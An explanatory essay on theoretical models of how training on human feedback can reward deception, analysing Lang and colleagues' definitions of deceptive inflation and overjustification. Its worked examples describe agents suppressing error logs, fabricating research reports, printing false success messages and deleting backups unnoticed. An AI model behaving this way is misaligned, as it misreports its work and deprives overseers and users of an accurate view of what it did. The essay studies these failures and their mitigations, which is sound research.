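# Idealized raters in formal models of deception learned from human feedback

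## The formal model and the rater it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. People compare pairs of outputs, a statistical model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training moves the AI toward outputs that the model predicts people will prefer. The method suits work that is hard to specify in advance but fairly easy to judge, such as writing a helpful answer or a readable summary. Its well-known weakness is that people can only reward what looks good to them, so an AI may learn to produce output that looks better than it is.

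A small theoretical literature formalizes this worry in definitions and proofs. The proofs use a mathematical model of the rater, the person who does the judging, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. This model idealizes the rater considerably, and how much the results apply to real training depends on which idealizations they rely on.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores outputs. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples outputs from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This adjustment changes the policy, the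 AI's rule for choosing actions or outputs. The standard recipe, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, limits the change with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the one that training started from.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it drew much of the interest in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert now describes it as one component of post-training among several. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Because no rater scores the work in that method, the theory of deceived raters mostly doesn't apply to it.

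Training a reward model requires some assumption about how a person's preferences turn into choices. The usual one goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. In research on agents it goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. The rater picks A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

Here G is the return, the total true value of what the AI did over a whole episode, and β (beta) is a positive number that sets how sensitive the rater is to differences in G. With β = 1, the rater picks the better option 73% of the time when its return is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. With β = 0.1, a difference of 3 gives only 57%. A rater with a very large β almost never picks the worse option. For any β, mistakes become rarer as the difference in return grows.

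Fitting the reward model is then ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the recorded choices as well as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a more complex process, useful because it gives a simple training loss. Among other things, the formula leaves out intransitive preferences. Because each output gets a single score, a modeled rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

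Theorists also like the formula because it can be inverted. Each gap in value corresponds to exactly one choice probability, so anyone who knows the probabilities can work out the gaps. For example, a rater who picks A 80% of the time must value A above B by 1.39/β. The probabilities for every pair determine the returns up to an additive constant, which does not affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that if raters see everything that happened and choose by the formula, enough comparisons determine what the AI ought to do.

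### What the rater sees and believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps nearly all of this but drops the assumption that the rater sees everything, because AI assistants browse the web and run software in the background. A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually not seen the pages the assistant read or the commands it ran.

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decision making. The world has a finite number of possible states, and each state has a reward. At each step the AI sees the full state and takes an action, and the next state depends on that action and on chance. An episode is a sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. The return G is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with an optional discount on later ones. The policy's true performance, J, is the average of G over the episodes the policy produces.

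An observation function determines what part of each state the rater sees, such as a line in a log file. Different courses of events can produce the same log, so on reading a log the rater forms a belief by assigning a probability to each possible course of events. Lang and colleagues collect these probabilities in a belief matrix, which has a row for every possible log and a column for every possible course of events. Multiplying the matrix by the list of true returns gives the return that the rater expects for each log. This is the apparent return, G_obs, and its average under a policy is J_obs. The rater in this model still cares about what truly happened and lacks only information about it.

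The choice formula stays the same, except that apparent returns replace true ones. But the learning algorithm is still standard RLHF, which treats every choice as if the rater had compared the events themselves. Inverting the formula now yields G_obs instead of G, and training favors the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues note that the same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular variant that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

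Two measures describe the rater's error. The overestimation error of an episode is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A policy's errors are the averages of these over its episodes. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater always judges an answer to be either certainly correct or certainly wrong, then the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the rater accepts.

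Both of the failures that Lang and colleagues define involve a comparison with a reference policy, for which they take the truly best policy. (It has nothing to do with the reference model in the KL penalty.)

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its J_obs is higher than that of the reference policy and its average overestimation error is higher too.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than that of the reference policy and its true performance J is lower too.

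In the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents notice it, is overjustification. The parents end up better informed, but the detour takes time and interrupts their television.

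The definitions don't refer to intention. Emmons says that the group deliberately left out the AI's internal reasoning because trial and error is enough to produce deception. If a behavior happens to make the rater overestimate how well the AI did, it gets better feedback, and training reinforces it.

The choice of reference policy strongly affects what counts as deceptive. Without some baseline, an idle AI might count as deceptive for failing to read out the phone book, since reading it out would have given the rater more accurate beliefs about its contents. Measuring only the rater's beliefs about value, and comparing against the truly best policy, removes such cases. An AI then counts as deceptive only if it leads the rater to overestimate value by more than the best policy would have. Emmons recalls that the group considered publishing a template that would let readers insert any reference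 policy, but decided against it because the choice could change the definition's meaning so much.

The main theorem assumes a deterministic observation function, meaning that the same events always produce the same log. If RLHF favors a policy that is not truly best, and does not favor some policy that is, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to the second. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic on averages. The theorem classifies RLHF's failures but does not determine whether RLHF fails in a given case. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which RLHF finds the best policy even though the rater overrates it.

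### Hiding a failed installation

In the leading example, an AI agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then, if it is worth trying, CUDA, the software for running computations on the card. The rater sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA with ordinary logging, or attempt it with a suffix on the command that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the same message appears in the log either way. If it fails, an error appears with ordinary logging but nothing appears with the suffix, so the rater can't tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop after the drivers.

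| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| CUDA installs, with either command | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error visible | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − r | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |

The parameter r ≥ 0 is the extra harm of hiding a failure. The rater's suspicion, p_H, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when a log doesn't mention CUDA. The apparent return of that log is a weighted average of the returns without and with a hidden failure, (1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r), which simplifies to the expression in the table.

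Let p be the chance that CUDA installs. An open attempt is worth 11p − 4(1 − p) on average, and this beats the sure 1 from stopping whenever p is above 1/3. In that range the agent ought to try, and to log openly. The two commands differ only after a failure. The open one then shows an error, with a return of −4, and the silent one shows a log that appears to be worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). Training rewards hiding when the second number is the larger, which is to say when

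p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

The success chance p has dropped out, and β never entered.

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. A rater has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before rating open logging higher, which is a lot of suspicion for an uneventful log. With r = 5 the threshold falls to 0.5, because the suspected failure is worse and the same suspicion therefore lowers the silent log's rating more. A rater with a suspicion of 0.6 would therefore train the agent to hide its failures when r is 1 and to show them when r is 5.

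With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the open attempt is worth 3.5 and appears to the rater to be worth the same. The silent attempt is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5. The rater overestimates it by 1.5 entirely because of the episodes in which CUDA failed and the rater gave even odds that the agent had never tried. The rater doesn't overestimate the open attempt, so both conditions for deceptive inflation hold.

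When p is below 1/3, the agent should stop after the drivers, but standard RLHF never finds this policy as long as success is possible. A silent attempt leads either to the same log as stopping or to a visible success, so it always appears better than stopping. If the rater's suspicion is under the threshold, training rewards the silent attempt, and the result is again deceptive inflation. If it is over the threshold, training rewards the open attempt, which will probably fail but clears the agent of suspicion, and the result is overjustification instead of deception. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_H = 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but appears to be worth −4.4, while the open attempt is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same.

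A companion example reverses the logging. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, whose installer in this example reports only errors. A silent log may therefore mean that NumPy installed successfully. A verbose option confirms success but carries a penalty of r for adding clutter that the rater would prefer not to read. A trusting rater trains the agent to stop after installing Python, since the rater takes the silent log as a sign of success, while a doubtful rater trains it to use the verbose option. When NumPy has an even chance of installing and r = 1, the trained behavior switches at a trust of 0.3. In both examples, the rater's prior attitude to a silent log determines which bad habit the agent learns.

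Lang and colleagues also checked the thresholds by simulation. For the CUDA example, they computed an artificial rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible episodes, fitted rewards to those probabilities by logistic regression, and solved for the best policy under the fitted rewards. With p fixed at 0.5, the best policy switched from hiding to open logging exactly at the formula's threshold. In the NumPy example, theory and simulation disagreed in four cases. The artificial rater was built to follow the model, and the rewards were fitted to its exact probabilities instead of a sample of choices, so agreement between theory and simulation confirms the algebra but is not evidence about people.

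### What the model idealizes

The example needs a rater who is peculiar in several ways, and Lang and colleagues are open about most of them.

**Boltzmann choice.** The model assumes that the rater works out an expected return for each log and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Lang and colleagues say this assumption is false in practice, citing among other things research on the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own tasks will take. They also list as a limitation that real people do not implicitly compute expected returns. They defend the assumption as "optimistic" because they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the model. They also give an example in which no pattern of choices would lead RLHF to the best policy.

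Emmons explains the reasoning on the AXRP podcast. A rater without noise would reveal only which option they prefer, while a Boltzmann rater who picks A 80% of the time also reveals exactly how strongly they prefer it. The formula therefore gives the learning algorithm more information than real choices plausibly contain. Emmons argues that if deception appears even with this extra information, it should also appear without it. This expectation is reasonable but unproven, and it could be tested against the ways people actually depart from the formula.

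**A fixed belief.** The belief matrix can contain any probabilities, and the main theorem does not require the rater to reason well, but the matrix cannot change with the policy. If it could, a rater who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it would make J_obs equal to J, and the problem would vanish. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, and it is, but a belief that never changes is unrealistic too. An agent that attempts CUDA and hides every failure produces a silent log only when CUDA has failed, so the correct value of p_H would be 1, but in the model it stays at its initial value. Lang and colleagues also concede that in a complex environment nobody holds beliefs about complete sequences of states. People form beliefs about a few features that matter to them.

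In the model, observations are fixed and deterministic, so the rater always sees the same thing in the same state. The step that recovers G_obs from the choices fails if observations are random. Fixed observations also mean that the rater cannot decide to investigate further, for example by opening a terminal to check whether CUDA is there. Observations depend on the state of the world and never directly on the AI's actions, which excludes an AI that reports on its own work. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising, but they leave this out of the analysis as an additional problem. This is a considerable omission for chatbots, whose output consists largely of statements to the rater.

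The model assumes a single stateless rater, who has the same values throughout and judges each pair independently of earlier pairs. Lang and colleagues justify the single set of values by pointing to cases where a written standard guides the choices, such as a constitution or model spec in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave. They contrast their rater with those in other theoretical work, where there are several types of rater that the data do not record, or where one rater has a hidden state that changes over time, somewhat like a mood.

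The model assumes exact learning from unlimited comparisons. The algorithm has the true choice probability for every pair and recovers the apparent return without error, and training then finds the policy that maximizes that return. In the CUDA example, 28 pairs cover everything that can happen, but no dataset comes close to that coverage for a language model. The assumption is reasonable for studying what feedback could reveal in principle, because if two accounts of the rater's values fit unlimited data equally well, no algorithm can choose between them with less data. It describes actual training much less well. The model has no KL penalty to hold the policy back from the maximum, and Emmons acknowledges to AXRP that the paper takes the RLHF-optimal policy as given without analyzing how training would arrive at it.

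### Three kinds of prediction

These idealizations matter to different degrees, depending on what one wants to predict.

The prediction that requires the least is that RLHF favors a policy worse than the best one available. It mostly requires that events of different value can look alike to the rater and that training optimizes how they look. In the CUDA example, this prediction holds at every level of rater suspicion when p is below 1/3, but when p is above 1/3, RLHF favors the best policy if the rater is suspicious enough.

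The agent may hide its errors, or it may overjustify, working to prove its good conduct. Which it does depends on the direction in which the rater is wrong, and in the examples that depends on whether the rater interprets silence charitably. A designer would want to know which failure to expect, because making the rater more suspicious discourages hiding but encourages overjustification.

Of the model's predictions, the threshold at which a failure starts needs the strongest assumptions. The figure of 0.83 holds only if the rater's suspicion is a single definite probability, returns are on a common numerical scale, the rater weights those returns by that probability, and the algorithm learns the result exactly. A small error in any of these assumptions changes the threshold.

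The argument from optimistic assumptions supports the claim that some failure occurs, since a learner that fails under favorable conditions will presumably fail under worse ones. It does not support claims about the type of failure or the threshold. A rater who departs from the Boltzmann formula, or whose suspicion drifts during a working day, may fall on the other side of 5/(5 + r), and the model would then predict open logging where it had predicted a hidden error, or the reverse.

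## What the deception theorem needs from the rater

Lang and colleagues' main theorem is that if RLHF wrongly prefers a policy to the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. One part of the proof establishes that RLHF maximizes the apparent return, and it relies on nearly all the idealized assumptions about the rater. The other part compares the errors of two policies using arithmetic that holds for any score, even one that doesn't reflect a person's judgment. So if real raters differ from the model, the theorem's conclusion can still be true but no longer describe anyone's beliefs.

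### How training recovers the apparent return

To get from choice probabilities to returns, the learning algorithm inverts the Boltzmann formula:

score(A) − score(B) = (1/β) × ln[P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

Since the rater applied the formula to apparent returns, the right side equals G_obs(A) − G_obs(B), and comparing every possible A with a fixed B recovers all the apparent returns up to one unknown constant. For the CUDA agent with r = 1, p_H = 0.5 and β = 1, a failure appears to be worth −2 with the error hidden and −4 with the error showing, so the rater picks the hidden one 88% of the time. The algorithm converts the 88% back into a difference of 2 in favor of hiding, although hiding is really worse by 1.

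The calculation uses the Boltzmann formula to relate the odds of a choice to differences in value. The algorithm must also know β, or it recovers the apparent returns in an unknown unit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines raters who give some comparisons more thought than others. Equal attention to every comparison only rescales the reward, but when attention is uneven, generally no single set of scores reproduces the choices.

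Suppose, for example, that three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2. The rater judges the best against the worst with β = 1, because the difference is obvious, but judges the two closer pairs with β = 0.5. The log-odds for the closer pairs are 0.5 each, so scores that fit those pairs put the best answer 1 above the worst, while the direct comparison puts it 2 above. No scores fit all three comparisons, so the algorithm can only find a compromise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate what raters value from how much attention they paid or which option they pick by default.

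Deterministic observation matters because of the logarithm. If the same episode can produce different observation logs, the recorded probability is an average over several logistic curves, and, as Lang and colleagues note, the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Pooling the choices of several raters with different views causes the same problem. Unlimited data gives the exact odds for every pair.

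A less obvious assumption is that the learning algorithm can give each whole episode its own score. It needs this freedom because apparent returns, unlike true returns, may not be sums of rewards for separate states. Emmons suggests on AXRP that a learner that inferred rewards for separate states might do better. It could work out which feature of an episode the raters liked, and the AI could then supply that feature without the wasteful display that had accompanied it. The recovery argument doesn't cover such a learner.

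### The part that is only arithmetic

For any single episode, either the overestimation error or the underestimation error is zero, so the first minus the second is always G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

average overestimate − average underestimate = J_obs − J

The policy that RLHF favors has a lower J than a truly better policy, but its J_obs is at least as high, so J_obs − J must be larger for it. The left side must be larger too, so the favored policy must have a higher average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower average underestimate (overjustification), or both, which completes the proof.

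At a suspicion of exactly 5/6, with r = 1 and p = 0.5, hiding and open logging tie with a J_obs of 3.5. Hiding is truly worse by 0.5 and the rater overestimates it by 0.5, yet it shows neither failure, because deceptive inflation requires a strictly higher J_obs. The main theorem excludes this case by requiring that RLHF not also favor the truly best policy. The restatement in the appendix omits that condition, so it is strictly speaking false.

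The argument also works for more reference policies than the theorem mentions. When AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether the theorem would hold for a different reference policy, Emmons tentatively said no. He is right that it doesn't hold for every reference policy. If the rater sees everything, every error is zero, so the favored policy shows neither failure relative to a worse one. But the proof requires only that the reference be truly better than the favored policy and, apart from ties, look worse. The reference doesn't have to be the best policy, which helps because nobody knows the best policy for a language model.

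The theorem does not depend on the rater, because G_obs could be any list of numbers. Suppose a developer scores answers by length, at one point per hundred words, without anyone reading them. A correct answer is truly worth 1 and a wrong one 0. One policy writes correct answers of a hundred words, and another writes wrong answers of three hundred. The second policy has a higher score (3 against 1) and a higher average overestimate (3 against 0), so it meets both conditions for deceptive inflation.

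*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem for an evaluator that assigns a reward to each observation, without requiring that the reward come from beliefs. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J and proves that if a policy with less than the best true return has the highest J_obs, its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, hiding has a true return 0.5 lower than open logging and an evaluation error 1.5 higher. The remaining 1 is the difference in their J_obs. This version allows ties and doesn't divide the error into overestimates and underestimates.

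The theorem's claim about people therefore comes entirely from the recovery argument, which identifies the score with what a rater expects. Where that identification is imperfect, the total error has two parts:

learned score − true return = (learned score − apparent return) + (apparent return − true return)

Only the second part concerns the rater's beliefs. A policy can satisfy the inequality for the learned score through the first part alone, without deceiving anyone. For example, it can write in a style that the reward model overvalues and that raters would mark down if they saw it. Showing that training deceives raters therefore requires measuring what raters believe, not just observing that a high-scoring policy is worse than it scores.

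Even when the score does match a person's belief, that belief may owe more to the person's reasoning than to the AI's behavior. On AXRP, Emmons considers a robot whose owner reasons very badly and, after seeing it open a refrigerator door, believes it has cleaned the whole house. The definition uses the owner's actual belief, so the robot's harmless act could count as inflation. Emmons replies that the definition fits best when the policy results from an optimization process, since training would select door-opening only if it earned approval. This is a good reply, but it again assumes that training followed the rater's approval.

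### Where the score's zero lies

Comparisons determine only the differences between the recovered scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted choices and the favored policy unchanged. But a score is an overestimate if it is above the true return and an underestimate if it is below, so the same shift can change which of these failures a policy shows.

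The table shows how adding a constant to every apparent return changes the errors of the hiding policy and the open policy in the CUDA example, with the same numbers as before. In the row for 0, nothing is added, and the rater's own beliefs determine the zero point.

| Constant added | Hiding: over / under | Open logging: over / under | Failure shown by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 11.5 / 0 | 10 / 0 | Deceptive inflation |
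| 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Deceptive inflation |
| −1 | 1 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 | Both |
| −10 | 0 / 8.5 | 0 / 10 | Overjustification |

Hiding counts only as inflation when the constant is zero or more, as both inflation and overjustification when it is between −3 and 0, and only as overjustification when it is −3 or less. The agent's behavior and the log are the same in every row, but in the last row an agent that suppresses its error messages falls under the definition meant for an agent that tries too hard to prove its good conduct.

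The relabeling also works in the other direction. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_H = 0.9, the suspicious rater trained the agent to attempt CUDA openly when it should have stopped, a failure classed as overjustification. Adding 10 to every apparent return makes the average overestimate 4.6 for stopping and 10 for the open attempt, so an agent that logs every error now counts as deceptive. In any finite example, adding a constant of large enough magnitude relabels every failure as inflation if the constant is positive and as overjustification if it is negative.

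In the original model this freedom doesn't arise, because the rater's beliefs fix the zero point of the apparent return. The rater's probabilities for the possible explanations of a log add up to 1, so the apparent return is a weighted average of true returns. Adding 100 to every true return would add 100 to every apparent return and leave the errors unchanged. In the CUDA example, the rater considers only explanations that fit the log, so if there is only one, the apparent return equals the true return. The classification is therefore meaningful in the original model, but it depends on a fact about the rater that the comparisons don't contain.

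Without knowing those beliefs, an auditor can find that a score ranks a worse policy higher, but can't tell whether raters are being fooled or the AI is wasting effort on reassuring them. These problems need opposite corrections. One way to learn those beliefs is to ask raters for absolute judgments, such as the probability that an answer is correct, alongside their comparisons. Where answers are either right or wrong, an accept-or-reject verdict already provides this information.

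Another way to fix the score's zero and unit is to anchor it to outcomes that raters can see in full. In the CUDA example, the learned scores for a visible success and a visible failure would be set to their true returns, 11 and −4. This works in theory, but someone must state true returns as numbers, and the Boltzmann formula must hold over a gap of 15. With β = 1, the formula predicts that the rater will pick the failure about once in 3.3 million comparisons, which is too rare to estimate from labels in practice. A chain of smaller comparisons could span the gap if the formula held for each one.

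The difference between two policies' evaluation errors doesn't depend on the zero, so it is 1.5 in every row of the table. Li and colleagues use this difference to set penalties in a game where a second AI, the monitor, reads the complete record of what the agent did and points out deception. A verifier then checks the monitor's claims and penalizes the agent when they are supported. Li and colleagues assume that the verifier is perfect and that a faithful policy is truly optimal. They prove that the agent and monitor will then both be faithful at equilibrium if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds the difference between its evaluation error and the faithful optimum's.

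For the CUDA agent, whose installation fails half the time, the condition requires a fine of more than 3 for each hidden failure. A fine just over 2 would make hiding unprofitable, because hiding raises apparent return by only 1 on average and the fine applies half the time. The condition requires more because the evaluation error also includes the true return lost by hiding, which the agent's payoff leaves out. If somebody can read the complete record, a designer can therefore discourage a misleading policy without having to classify it as inflation or overjustification.

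### When two outcomes look the same

The arithmetic shows what follows if RLHF prefers a worse policy, but not whether it does. A cleverer or more suspicious rater could not always prevent that preference. In Example D.4 of their appendix, Lang and colleagues drop the Boltzmann formula and show that sometimes no way of choosing between options would help. They require only that the probabilities of picking each option in a pair add up to 1, which allows for raters who are biased, perverse or brilliant.

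The agent chooses once among three actions, each of which normally leads to a different outcome. Two of the outcomes look identical to the rater, and one of these two is the best of the three. The action that normally leads to the best outcome occasionally leads to the third outcome instead, which looks different to the rater.

In a hypothetical example, an agent asked for a research report can admit at once that it has found nothing, fabricate a report, or do the research. Research succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in the same admission. A genuine report is worth 1, an admission and a fabrication are each worth 0, and the rater can't tell a genuine report from a fabricated one.

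The rater treats all reports alike, so RLHF learns one score for reports and one for admissions. If reports score higher, fabrication scores best, because it produces a report every time and research does so only 90% of the time. If admissions score higher, the agent gives up immediately. In both cases research comes second, although it is worth 0.9 and each of the alternatives is worth nothing. Lang and colleagues omit a third case, in which the two scores are equal. Training then favors none of the three actions, so the agent might do the research, but only by luck.

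This limits an idea that Emmons describes on AXRP as "strategically choosing B", where B is the belief matrix. A rater might adopt beliefs for the behavior they produce rather than for their accuracy. In the CUDA example this can work when p is above 1/3, because enough suspicion of silent logs leads to the best policy, which never produces a silent log. For the research agent, no attitude to reports has a comparable effect.

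The result depends on several premises, including the slip, which is the chance that genuine research fails. If genuine research never failed, it would tie with fabrication whenever reports scored higher, and training would favor neither. With some chance of an honest failure, training favors fabrication instead. The premise is realistic, since real work can usually fail in ways that fabrication can't.

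A second premise is that the rater's rule stays fixed while the policy changes. A rater who knew that the agent was fabricating would value its reports at 0, and one who knew that it was doing research would value them at 1. Research would then have the higher apparent return, consistent with Lang and colleagues' proof that J_obs equals J for a perfect reasoner who knows the policy. This knowledge comes from outside the single report, but a rater who knew less could get some of it by judging work in batches. An agent that does research will admit failure about one time in ten, so a long run of reports without an admission is evidence of fabrication. Standard RLHF cannot use this evidence because it scores each episode independently.

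The premise most open to challenge is that the two outcomes always look identical. Real raters can sometimes follow a citation or run the code. Suppose the rater checks a share q of reports and gives those their true value, rates unchecked reports at 0.5, and rates admissions of failure at 0. If training maximizes the average rating, fabrication earns 0.5(1 − q), and research earns 0.9 × [0.5(1 − q) + q]. Research earns more once q is above 0.053, or slightly more than one report in twenty. If research fails half the time instead of one time in ten, the rater has to check more than a third of the reports. Harder work needs more checking because an honest agent has to admit failure more often, and each admission is rated 0.

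A rater who sometimes checks therefore escapes the example by seeing more, without choosing any better. The calculation uses numerical ratings, which can be averaged directly. If the rater compared reports instead, random checks would run into the problem with logarithms described above, although they would still favor the genuine report over the fabricated one. The escape also requires the learner to receive information that distinguishes the two kinds of report. If a genuine and a fabricated report have the same text, a reward model that reads only the text the rater normally reads must give both the same score, however many checks inform the labels. The designer then has to apply the checks during the agent's training or give the reward model the agent's full record.

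Checking also has a limit that more checking during training cannot remove. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. It proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that gives the answers evaluators would accept behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the evaluators are right. Their answers differ later, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong.

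For the research agent, this means that checking can make research the best-scoring action on the kinds of report raters can check, but it doesn't guarantee what the agent does on other kinds. The result rules out certainty that an agent is honest, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It also doesn't rule out strategies that examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behavior.

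### Overrated and still the best

Lang and colleagues show in Example D.7 that overestimation can vary independently of how badly RLHF has gone wrong. An agent has four actions, a, b, c and d. Each leads to the outcome with the same letter, except that one action sometimes leads to a different outcome. The rater cannot tell outcome a from b, or c from d, and considers the members of each pair equally likely, so the apparent return of an outcome is the average return for its pair. Lang and colleagues specify only the order of the returns, and the numbers below are example values that fit that order.

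| True returns of a, b, c, d | Slip | RLHF picks | True return of the pick | Apparent return of the pick | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −20, 4, 2 | d becomes b, 10% | c | 4 | 3 | a, worth 10 |
| 10, −20, 4, 12 | d becomes b, 10% | c | 4 | 8 | a, worth 10 |
| 10, 8, 2, 0 | a becomes d, 50% | b | 8 | 9 | b, worth 8 |
| 10, 8, 2, 0 | b becomes d, 50% | a | 10 | 9 | a, worth 10 |

In the first two rows the agent picks c and loses 6 compared with the best action. It avoids a because a looks the same as the disastrous b. The two rows differ only in the value of d, which the trained agent never produces, but that changes c from underrated to overrated. In the last two rows RLHF finds the best action, which the rater overrates in one case and underrates in the other.

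An audit that measured only how far raters overestimate a trained AI would thus flag the third row, where nothing better was available, and pass the first, where the agent gave up more than half the achievable return. The audit would have to compare the AI with some better policy, as the theorem does. Under that comparison, the first row counts as overjustification because the rater underestimates c by 1 and would have underestimated a by 15. But the agent has done nothing to inform the rater, who still can't tell c from d. It has only chosen an action that the rater couldn't mistake for the disaster. The formal category of overjustification therefore includes simply avoiding anything that might look bad, which Emmons's example of a child carrying a broom through the living room doesn't suggest.

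## Raters whose view and beliefs are not fixed

In the formal model, the rater sees exactly one log for each course of events and always interprets a given log the same way. Neither is true of real raters. Whether they notice a line can depend on which excerpt the interface displays or how hurriedly they read, and someone who has watched an agent for months will interpret its silence differently than a newcomer will.

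### The same events, different logs

When observations are random, the algorithm no longer recovers the apparent return, because it takes the logarithm of a choice frequency that is already averaged over different observations. This error can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent finishes a job early by deleting the user's backups, which makes the job worth −20, while a careful job is worth 0. The interface shows a random excerpt of the log, which includes the deletion one time in ten. A rater who sees the deletion values the quick job correctly. Otherwise the rater suspects nothing and values it at 1. The quick job's average apparent value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, which is below the careful job's 0. But with β = 1, the rater prefers the quick job 73% of the time when the deletion is hidden and almost never when it is visible, or 66% overall. The algorithm converts 66% into a lead of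 0.65 for the quick job, so training favors deleting the backups. A rater who sees the deletion can only choose the other option, however bad the deletion is, so the comparisons contain little information about its severity.

The careless policy also fits neither formal category. Its J_obs is lower than the careful policy's, which rules out deceptive inflation, and the rater underestimates neither job, which rules out overjustification. Yet the rater overestimates the careless job by 18.9 on average. The main theorem therefore needs deterministic observation, because without it RLHF can favor a disastrous policy that is neither deceptive nor overjustifying under the formal definitions.

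### When the AI shapes what the rater sees

The original model's rule that observations never depend directly on the AI's actions is less restrictive than it sounds, because actions change the state. For example, the CUDA agent's suffix leads to a state in which a failure leaves no trace. A message written by the AI could also count as part of the state, and the theorem would still apply. But the agent could then choose any message, and the rater would need a belief about each possible one.

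Suppose that the CUDA agent can print the success message itself. Let s be the rater's suspicion that such a message is false, and suppose a false message is as bad as a hidden failure, which is worth −5 when r = 1. The message then appears to the rater to be worth 11 − 16s. After a failure, printing it looks better than showing the error unless s is above 15/16, or about 0.94. The threshold for hiding the error was 0.83. If the agent prints the message in every episode, the log is the same whether or not CUDA works, so training no longer rewards installing it. An agent that could only hide errors still had a reason to try installing CUDA, because only a real success produced the message.

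But control over the rater's view does not always serve deception. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistants that have exactly the same goals as the user but must learn what those goals are. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and given the user strictly more information. They find three reasons why even such an assistant might interfere.

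The first reason to interfere is to pass on information. In one example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. It does best to remove the incompatible ones, and a user who takes the shortened list at face value then picks a version that works. The assistant no longer has this reason if it knows nothing that the user doesn't, or if it can tell the user what it knows. Emmons and colleagues still expect some interference from assistants that can talk, because messages take time to read and users may misunderstand them.

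An assistant may also interfere to learn what the user wants. In their example, a user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, both optimized for ordinary processors. The assistant must later choose between another such machine and one optimized for graphics processors, and it doesn't know which the user prefers. By making one of the user's two options look like a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from the user's choice. This is much closer to lying than shortening a list is. It is unnecessary if the user and assistant can exchange messages freely. It is also unnecessary if the user plays optimally, but here that would mean following a prearranged code in which picking the first machine signals a preference for graphics processors.

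The remaining reason is the user's own errors. A user must choose between two command flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which flag is better, so with the summary that flag has an expected value of 4. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual lowers the average because it reveals when the better flag is worth only 1, and a Boltzmann-rational user errs more often when the two values are close. The effect is small and depends entirely on the choice formula, since a user who always picked the better flag would average 4 either way.

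Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which an artificial user picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The user sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute for some of the products and can hide products from the user. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for the user. With a more rational user, hiding too many products lost the information the user had. An assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid.

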